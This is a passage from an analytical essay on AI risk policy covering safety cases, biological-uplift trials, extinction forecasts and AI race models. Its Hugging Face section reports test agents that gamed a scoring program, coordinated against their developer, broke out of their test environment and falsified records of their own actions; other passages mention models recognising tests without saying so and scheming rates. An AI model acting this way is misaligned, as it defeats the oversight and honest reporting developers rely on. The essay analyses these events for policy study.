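Khlaaf and Myers West say that America set its safety thresholds largely through broad democratic deliberation, even during the Cold War. But until Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, the same agency promoted and regulated nuclear power, and much of its work was secret. The commission's successor as regulator published safety goals for power plants in 1983, about 25 years after the first full-scale American plant opened.

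Britain also adopted safety methods before setting a numerical standard for risk. Its nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, 23 years before the regulator published its guidelines on tolerable risk. Safety cases can evidently be useful before a society has decided how safe is safe enough. Public deliberation did eventually influence nuclear safety, but later than the paper implies.

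Starr's limits applied to nuclear power stations, which makes them weak support for another claim drawn from the Cold War, that a country can compete without lowering its standards. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that there was an arms race in nuclear weapons but not in nuclear power. Governments believed that a late weapon might lose them a war, whereas a late power station cost its owner money. Standards inside the weapons programmes would be a fairer comparison. Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate for AI, because a bank and an army can use versions of the same model.

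A government might still keep high standards because they help it compete. RAND describes national competition in AI as five related races, including one to manage large-scale AI risk. Accidents and misuse reduce what a country gains from AI, so a country that prevents them could gain more than its rivals. But a leader who expects to lose within months may not wait for that benefit.

### Capability and reliability in 2026

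Khlaaf and Myers West called claims about AI's dangerous capabilities speculative and wrote that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. If this means that AI is too weak to do serious damage by itself, the claim became hard to defend after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

That attack also poses a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who think most of the risk comes from deployment and expect a badly behaved system to fail early tests before anyone trusts it with important decisions. The agents did misbehave in a test, but the test itself caused the harm. Rules that applied only to finished products would not have covered the test.

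The case against trusting these systems has held up better. Khlaaf and Myers West warned that AI fails in unpredictable ways, and the attack on Hugging Face is a good example. A conventional hazard analysis would have required the testers to ask beforehand what the agents could reach if their containment failed. Dangerous skill at hacking is also poor evidence that a model is fit for other jobs its owner gives it, such as translating intercepted calls accurately or telling soldiers from civilians.

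### What safety-case researchers reply

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at York, agree with much of the criticism. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to the method's success in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That success doesn't justify the AI version if it leaves out the parts that made the method work.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI researchers start their safety cases too late. Engineers build a safety case from the start of a system's design until its retirement, whereas AI researchers mostly wait until a model is finished and then argue that tests have found nothing too dangerous. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it did not crash in tests. Feakins and colleagues also find mistakes in how AI researchers construct their arguments. In one published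 example, researchers claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks and give evidence, but omit the reasoning that should connect the two.

But they see a young field that needs help from safety engineers, and they find "significant rigour" in its test methods. They think catastrophic risks can fit into an ordinary safety case. They outline an example that covers two risks. One is that a model helps someone with CBRN weapons, and the other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears aligned during testing and pursues other goals later. For CBRN weapons, the developer would filter dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, restrict access, monitor use after release and record the remaining risk.

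In the outline, the old method gives each safeguard a place in the argument, but the figures for how well the safeguards work are still placeholders, such as "X%".

The two groups disagree most about who may accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues say that regulators, users and developers need to decide how much risk to tolerate, but that the "risk owner", often the operator, then decides whether to accept what is left or spend more on reducing it. A developer can therefore accept some risk without breaking with established practice, provided a regulator or industry standard sets a limit. Khlaaf and Myers West are stricter, and criticise an earlier paper by Habli and others for leaving the decision to "AI advisors".

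Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that safety cases are useful. He thinks they make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case consists largely of evidence collected throughout development, and that engineers already call the box-ticking kind "paper safety".

### Setting a death rate without an accident record

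A government could easily choose a tolerable death rate for AI, but showing that a system met it would be much harder. If a device works every time in about 3/*p* independent tests, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below *p*. The valve in the chemical plant is allowed to fail 2 times in 10,000, so they would need about 15,000 tests without a failure. They would need about three million years of operation without a catastrophe to show with the same confidence that an AI system causes less than one in a million years.

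Nuclear engineers have a similar problem, because serious accidents are rare. They estimate the risk from the failure rates of a plant's parts. If two independent valves each fail once in 100 demands, they will fail together once in 10,000. But if one defect can disable both valves, this calculation greatly underestimates the risk. AI safeguards may share defects in this way. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research showing that attacks on one model often work on others. Feakins and colleagues also expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for AI.

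They do find some usable numbers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The two reported that a training method cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. If that counts as a reduction in risk, it is at least tenfold, which is only the minimum for the lowest safety integrity level. Even this comparison is generous, because the figures come from tests, and nobody knows how often the same situations arise in ordinary use or how often scheming would lead to deaths.

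The objection is weaker for many of the systems that Khlaaf and Myers West care about most. Testers can measure how often a model mistranslates a sentence or misidentifies a vehicle, so a government could set a maximum error rate for each use without estimating the chance of extinction. For loss of control, regulators could limit events that testers can count, such as agents escaping their test environment. Such a limit would be easier to enforce than a maximum death rate, but regulators would still have to judge how many escapes lead to a disaster.

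## Evidence for the catastrophic claims

Evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe can come from tests of what a model knows, trials of what people can do with its help, or real events. Knowledge tests are cheap to run but easy to misread, because a model can answer hard questions about viruses and still be little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Practical trials measure the danger more directly, but they are slow and expensive. Real events are the most convincing evidence, but all of them so far have been much smaller than the catastrophes people fear.

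### Early biology studies

RAND and OpenAI published the best-known early studies of biological uplift in 2024. Each compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that public studies of this kind mostly tested planning on paper and searching for information, and that few had tested whether a model helps with laboratory work.

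Meanwhile, the models' test scores rose. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) consists of difficult multiple-choice questions about virology, some involving images. Human experts scored 22.1% on average. Claude Mythos 5 scored 56%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. This is good evidence that the model can answer virology questions that many virologists can't. It is weaker evidence of uplift, because a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

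When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stricter protections to keep the model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It called this "a precautionary decision". The model's improving results had made the danger harder to rule out, but the company had not shown that the model could help anyone build a weapon.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

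Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Both groups had four hours of training in using language models.

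Participants worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. The five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Participants received goals without instructions, and assessors did not know which group the work came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the totals equal, so we can learn very little from this comparison. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the other group would succeed. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

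The results for individual tasks looked better for the models. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group. The difference was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly every session, and because the study compared several tasks, one such result could be due to chance. But the AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

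To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed at a task without AI, the estimate implies that about 28% would succeed with it, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The result is therefore compatible with no effect and with a large one, such as a doubling of the success rate, but it makes a tenfold uplift per task very unlikely for these models and users.

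A modest uplift per task could still compound over a long project. If AI made each of three independent steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be almost three times as likely to succeed. But Hong and colleagues' model did not show this compounding. Its estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, again with a wide interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

Models that beat experts on tests gave participants little help in the trial. The models could give them step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong answers about cloning. Users' belief that the models were helping fell during the trial, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

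Novices gained far more from AI on tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to weapons. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The two studies' ratios are not directly comparable, because one measures accuracy at a computer and the other measures success in a laboratory. But together the studies suggest that practical skill was still a serious obstacle for novices in 2025.

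The laboratory trial may exaggerate what a novice could do, because Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials and simplified some tasks. It may also underestimate the danger, since later models are stronger and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. No comparable public laboratory trial appears to have used models from 2026.

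### What Anthropic found in 2026

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not reached CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

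Its strongest piece of evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Three biologists worked on plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Judges estimated that such plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI.

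Anthropic took the generalist teams' first- and second-place finishes as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if all six teams were equally able, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by luck. Every team also had the model, so the exercise can't show whether the specialists would have won without it. The figure of 72.5 days is the judges' guess.

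In a second trial, five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Each team had a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. The non-experts reported moderate to high uplift from the model on most parts of the plan, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also found that the model rarely produced new ideas and sometimes went ahead with plans after identifying flaws in them.

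Anthropic ran most of these tests itself. A panel from the consultancy Deloitte questioned the model separately and reached similar conclusions about its strengths. Outside experts also graded some of the plans. None of these evaluators confirmed that a design would work, because nobody built one. The designs will probably remain untested, since building a weapon to check a model's advice would be dangerous and illegal.

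Anthropic says it would apply the CB-1 label to Mythos 5 by default unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. That is a sensible rule for deciding on safeguards, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. But it makes the label a precaution, which does not prove that novices can now build biological weapons.

Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July. In September it stated the first more firmly, judging that Claude Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities" but falls short of CB-2, with some uncertainty. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside commentary, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2 but finds the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human tests, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test, the model may have had far fewer resources than the human participants,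 so its score may understate its ability. The reviewers found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to assess the chemical and biological risks before release.

Outside assessors sometimes disagree with Anthropic. The company claimed that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

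### Attempts at misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of biological research that could be used for either medicine or weapons, according to FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

Anthropic says the scientists got around its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. In May one of them asked Claude to help with a grant application for experiments on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. But The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims. A scientist in a blocked country might hide their location just to use a good research tool.

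These cases are good evidence that trained scientists want help with sensitive research and will evade controls to get it. They don't establish that anyone was building a weapon or that Claude gave anyone an ability they lacked. These scientists also differ from the novices in the laboratory trial. Helping a skilled scientist a little could be more dangerous than helping a beginner a lot if the beginner will fail anyway.

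### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

The public evidence on chemical weapons is thinner than on biology. Experts who questioned Mythos 5 for Anthropic rated its help with chemistry at or near a specialist's level, somewhat higher than its help with biology. In a separate trial, Anthropic reports significant uplift for seven chemists who worked with the model, compared with three who had only the internet. The plans looked plausible on paper, but the model made arithmetic errors, could not solve the problems of scaling up production, and presented invented figures as confidently as real ones. With only three people in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad chemist could have changed the result substantially.

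The *System Card* has no separate results for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. An attacker would need to obtain radioactive material and handle it without being caught or dying before the attack. A model might help with planning, but there is little public evidence of how much.

Nuclear weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a model can't supply. Producing either takes large facilities that are hard to hide, so better advice would help a small group less than a government that already has such facilities. Much of the relevant knowledge is secret, which makes it hard for a developer to publish convincing tests. The *System Card* has no separate nuclear results. Someone who cites "CBRN" uplift as a single danger is therefore mostly relying on evidence about biology and chemistry.

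### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence about loss of control comes from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in its hacking test and meant to isolate them from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board they had made and that about 700 took part in the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

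Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they could produce correct answers without doing the work. But they wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had got the answers, so they set up large joint projects to deceive it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these projects. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

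The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks. They researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained some successful falsification, all of it small-scale. One agent coordinated others, giving them hundreds of assignments.

Since July, it has been hard to dismiss large-scale cooperation among agents against their developer's wishes as speculative. A strong push towards a good score was enough to make the agents cause trouble, without human-like motives or hatred of people.

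But the incident falls short of the disasters described in the public debate. METR's account does not establish that OpenAI was unable to stop the agents. Activity dropped after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR does not know why so many ended at once. The agents were also taking a hacking test, where breaking into systems was close to what OpenAI had asked them to do. They might behave quite differently in ordinary work.

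The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants investigators to answer, including whether particular training runs taught the agents to behave this way and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The answers matter for policy because a developer could fix a single flawed training method, but if most ways of training capable agents encourage the same behaviour, every leading company has the problem.

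METR's investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. METR says the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where METR notes otherwise. The researchers had about 1,300 long transcripts and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They did not cover the earlier incidents during training or a later breach of OpenAI's own systems.

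One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and suggested that it might be the last. It is fair to call the attack a warning that justified precautions, such as the pauses that followed. The suggestion that there might not be another warning before something much worse is a forecast, and the investigation contains no evidence that could settle it.

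Ordinary safety tests can't fully settle the question either. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from Mythos 5's own misbehaviour to be "very low", though higher than for its models before Mythos Preview. It also found that the model often seemed to recognise when it was being tested, and did not always mention this. Good behaviour in tests is less reassuring when the model may behave differently outside them.

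### Surveys and forecasts of extinction

Researchers have tried to estimate the risk by asking experts. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of predicting events) debated for months. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In a larger 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate among 2,778 AI researchers was a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power.

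The experts disagree widely among themselves. A quarter of the AI experts in the tournament put the risk at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) reports that, in another study, the estimates of a group of sceptics and a group of concerned forecasters differed by a factor of 250.

These numbers are better evidence of what people believe than of the risk itself. They show that serious concern is common among specialists, which is a reason to investigate, but such wide disagreement suggests that the evidence is too weak to produce agreement.

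In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that these probabilities are guesses and that governments should not rely on them. Forecasters have neither past AI catastrophes to count nor a reliable theory to use instead. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts, but AI risk depends on future inventions and political decisions.

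Even a good track record would not show that a forecaster's estimates for very rare events are accurate. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. They disagree only about the rarest events, so their average scores are almost the same. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two forecast different sets of events with widely varying probabilities, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

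Those figures depend heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, a rough calculation with the first scoring rule suggests that about a thousand questions would usually be enough to tell them apart. A habit of exaggerating rare risks is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor imply. Still, someone good at forecasting rare floods or bank failures might be poor at forecasting extinction from AI.

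Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. This may well be true, but it doesn't show how large the bias is.

Some replies defend the use of numbers. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable and can complement other methods such as scenario planning. Others can at least compare a forecast of "5%" with later forecasts. But accountability works best for events that happen soon and often, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of AI progress.

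Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader of their essay made a more damaging objection, asking how they can know that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. They want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, but the reader thinks such policies should also work if the risk is high.

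Part of their answer is that people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but it does not clearly favour developers. A company that builds a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and those people could ask the company to justify the risk.

A single estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe combines the danger of the technology with predictions about how people will respond to it. An expert who says 10% has already factored in guesses about regulation and competition. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses such a number to argue for or against racing. A government deciding whether to race needs to compare the risk if it races with the risk if it doesn't, and a survey that asks for only one number can't provide both.

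Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would ask experts for more than a probability. He imagines a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, and as many as four could, so the chance of rolling a star is between one-sixth and four-sixths. Someone guessing from the visible sides would say one-third. All three answers are reasonable, and the gap between the lowest and highest comes from ignorance of the hidden sides.

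Two experts can both estimate a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe while having very different amounts of evidence. One might have enough evidence to be 25% certain of a catastrophe and 75% certain that there won't be one. The other might have evidence worth only 0.1% for a catastrophe and 0.3% against, and be ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. Both could arrive at 25% because each has three times as much evidence against a catastrophe as for it. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to ask how strong the evidence is on each side. His method still relies on experts' judgment, but it shows how much of an estimate comes from evidence.

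### Making a claim less speculative

*Converging Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report funded by the Future of Life Institute, suggests questions for assessing AI policies. They include who or what is supposed to cause the harm, what evidence would support or challenge the claim, and whether that evidence will arrive in time.

"AI will enable a biological attack" is too vague to test. A testable claim would name a type of user, such as novices with a few months to spare, and say how much a particular model raises their chance of completing a stated set of harmless laboratory tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the completion rate from 6% to 12% with a conventional statistical test, researchers would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. They would also need separate trials with trained scientists.

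A count of agents that escaped their test environments is weak evidence of loss-of-control risk unless the developer also publishes how many agents it ran. Outside researchers could repeat the tests on models from several companies and check whether the agents resist correction as well as whether they cheat. Consistent results would be much stronger evidence than one week of incidents at OpenAI.

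Experiments can't measure the risk of extinction directly, but they can test some of the steps that might lead to it. An argument that AI will escape, copy itself, evade shutdown and then overpower governments contains at least four claims. Experiments in sealed environments could provide evidence about the first three. The fourth would still be partly a judgment about how the world would respond, and forecasters should say so instead of giving only a single percentage.

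Even good evidence can arrive late. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after their last session, and Anthropic released Mythos 5 four months later. If a government waits for a large laboratory trial, the results will usually be about models that developers have already replaced.

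## Whether a lead makes AI safer

Suppose that a country is deciding whether to join an AI race. Its only rival, left alone, would build an AI with a 30% chance of causing a disaster. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If the country joins the race, it wins 60% of the time, and its own AI then has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The rival wins the other 40% of the time, but competition has made it hurry, so its risk has risen to 40%. The total risk if the country joins is:

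0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 40% = 28%

Joining reduces the risk by two percentage points. If the race raises the rival's risk to 45% instead, the total risk is 30% and joining no longer reduces it. The same is true if the country's chance of winning falls to 50%, or if hurrying raises its own risk to a little over 23%. A country can therefore be much more careful than its rival and more likely to win, yet barely reduce the risk by racing.

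The calculation counts only disasters that the AI itself causes. Someone who also fears living under the rival's domination would accept a somewhat higher risk of such a disaster. But anyone who claims that racing makes AI safer needs evidence about how far ahead the country is, how careful its rival is, how much the race hurries each of them, and how much the lead improves safety.

### A model of the race

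*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

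Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between the teams. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care which of them wins, and if *e* is 1, each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the lead determines how safe the leader can afford to be. Call the lead Δ and the leader's safety level *s*. To catch up, the second team would have to lower its own safety to *s* − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore has no reason to catch up as long as *s* − Δ is no larger than *s*(1 − *e*), and the leader can raise its safety, up to the maximum of 1, as far as:

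*s* = Δ ÷ *e*

With total hostility, a lead of 0.3 lets the leader choose a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If hostility is half as strong, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6. In this model, a lead makes AI safer, but halving hostility helps as much as doubling the lead.

When μ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions can gain an advantage as large as the one the best possible team has over the worst. In that case, the paper's formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

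| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, more teams and more hostility between them generally make disaster more likely. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts precautions to stay ahead. Risk falls in every case as capability matters more relative to skipping precautions (a higher μ), because a team then gains less by skipping them. If μ is large and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can even reduce the danger, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

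Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams build trust, share discoveries or merge. Their model gives less support to a country that wants to race for the sake of safety. In the model, teams get their leads by luck rather than by hurrying, and a newcomer is one more competitor. All the teams have the same motives, so the model cannot represent a careful developer that joins to displace a careless one.

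A developer six months behind can still cause a disaster six months later. A model in which the race ends when somebody builds the first AI leaves out this risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a simulated race and let them choose between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind drove them towards unsafe development. If real developers behave in the same way, one country's lead may make its own AI safer and its rival's more dangerous.

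### A later model with shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that choose how fast to do research. They pass through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A disaster at one laboratory ruins all three, so each gets the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger. The first laboratory to finish also usually wins a commercial prize.

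In the main scenario, the racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of disaster. If a rule held them all to one pace chosen in their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1%. The 18 months and 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the model does not test them.

The comparison between remedies is more useful than the risk figures. Making every laboratory devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, cuts the risk only to 53.6% if they go on racing. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so a leader that hopes to improve the whole field by example would increase the industry's safety much less than a common rule would.

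Gan also qualifies the idea that ignorance is safest. If the laboratories published all their capability research immediately, nobody could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would choose if they cooperated. A laboratory that knows a rival is close has reason to hurry, unless it also has the rival's methods. Gan cites another recent model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. In practice, laboratories publish late and incompletely. Full, immediate publication would also help foreign rivals, which supporters of a national lead want to avoid.

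### How far ahead America is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. According to its *Open-weight models*, the group reported in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months since January 2026. In October, it found a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

These comparisons are between open and closed models, not countries, although many of the strongest open models are Chinese. The same index allows a rough comparison of China and America. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. But Kimi's score has an error range of about 148 to 159, and the top of that range is most of the way from Kimi's score to those of the best American models of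 April 2026.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own published results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, but its estimate is probably more accurate because it committed to a set of tests in advance and included some that are not public.

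A similar disagreement followed in June, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the model could match the agentic abilities of models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was close to GPT-5.2, a model six months older, in overall ability, and close to Opus 4.6, a model four months older, in hacking ability. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on a private programming test, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8.

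The gap between open and closed models often looks larger on private tests than on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also warns that companies hosting open models for outside testers sometimes run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

Most of these measurements are between four and eight months. That is consistent with Anthropic's estimate of at least several months but well short of the 12 to 24 months the company wants. The measurements are mainly comparisons of released models, so they provide little information about what companies are using internally.

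A country's chance of finishing first depends on more than the size of its current lead. One that is six months ahead today may be more than 60% likely to finish first if it keeps its advantage in chips, and much less likely if its rival steals its models.

### How careful the rival is

Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories are less careful than American ones. It says that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories published any safety evaluation results, and that none disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) is consistent with part of this. It found no published chemical or biological tests for DeepSeek R1 and more than ten for Claude Opus 4. But a laboratory may run tests without publishing them, so the count is better evidence of how open laboratories are than of how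 careful they are.

Anthropic also cites a finding that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The finding comes from a 2025 evaluation by CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST. The testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, on the version of R1 released in May 2025. The 94% therefore measures how easily someone could trick that model, not how often it helped people who simply asked.

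The newer results are more mixed. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak, but complied with all ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Because GLM-5.2 is open-weight, a user who runs it privately can remove its refusals. A fair comparison has to consider the decision to release the weights as well as the training.

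The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed no Chinese company in its top three, but its reviewers praised measures that Chinese regulation requires, including content labels and incident reports. They also found that outside reviews of frontier companies, including American ones, were far from independent.

This evidence is mostly about misuse and disclosure. It shows little about whether a Chinese laboratory would keep control of a much more powerful system, and the risk of losing control is a large part of the 30% in the example. American developers have had the most serious known losses of control, partly because they have the most capable agents. Chinese laboratories probably take less care to prevent misuse at present, but nobody has measured how much more likely they are to cause a catastrophe.

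No one has measured how much competition adds to that risk, either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. American progress alarms some people in China. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote in response to Claude Mythos Preview that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Anthropic treats the remark as a sign of America's lead, but it also shows how a lead can frighten a rival into hurrying.

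There may also be more than one rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most had far fewer resources than today's leading companies. But if computing power and methods became cheap enough for some of them to catch up, beating China would no longer determine who builds dangerous AI.

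### What safety work costs

Countries racing to build AI often see safety measures as slowing them down. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to estimate how much the rules that American lawmakers had proposed would slow AI development. Under bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the largest developers would publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

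Alexander starts with METR and Apollo Research, which already run such tests on annual budgets he estimates at $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work, which is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion he expects OpenAI to spend on training GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that delay, staff and complexity would raise the cost to about 1%. He adds another 1% for the demands he expects next, such as outside audits and checks on the location of chips.

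He estimates that America has ten times as much computing power as China. Losing 2% of that computing power would reduce the advantage to about 9.8 times. If the full advantage gives America a lead of one to two years, as he thinks, the lead would shrink by roughly three to six days.

For comparison, he cites an estimate that selling China advanced American chips would cut the advantage to about twofold. Some safety rules could even lengthen the lead, because companies that have to keep their models from escaping or being tampered with also become harder to spy on.

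But this mainly covers finding out whether a model is dangerous. If a test finds a serious problem, the developer may have to stop, as some did for weeks in 2026, or do research that takes much longer. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment, and the common rule in Gan's model adds more than four years. A government can easily bear the burden of the rules that Alexander describes, but it could still lose its lead if it slowed down as much as the danger might require.

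### What the leader can do with the time

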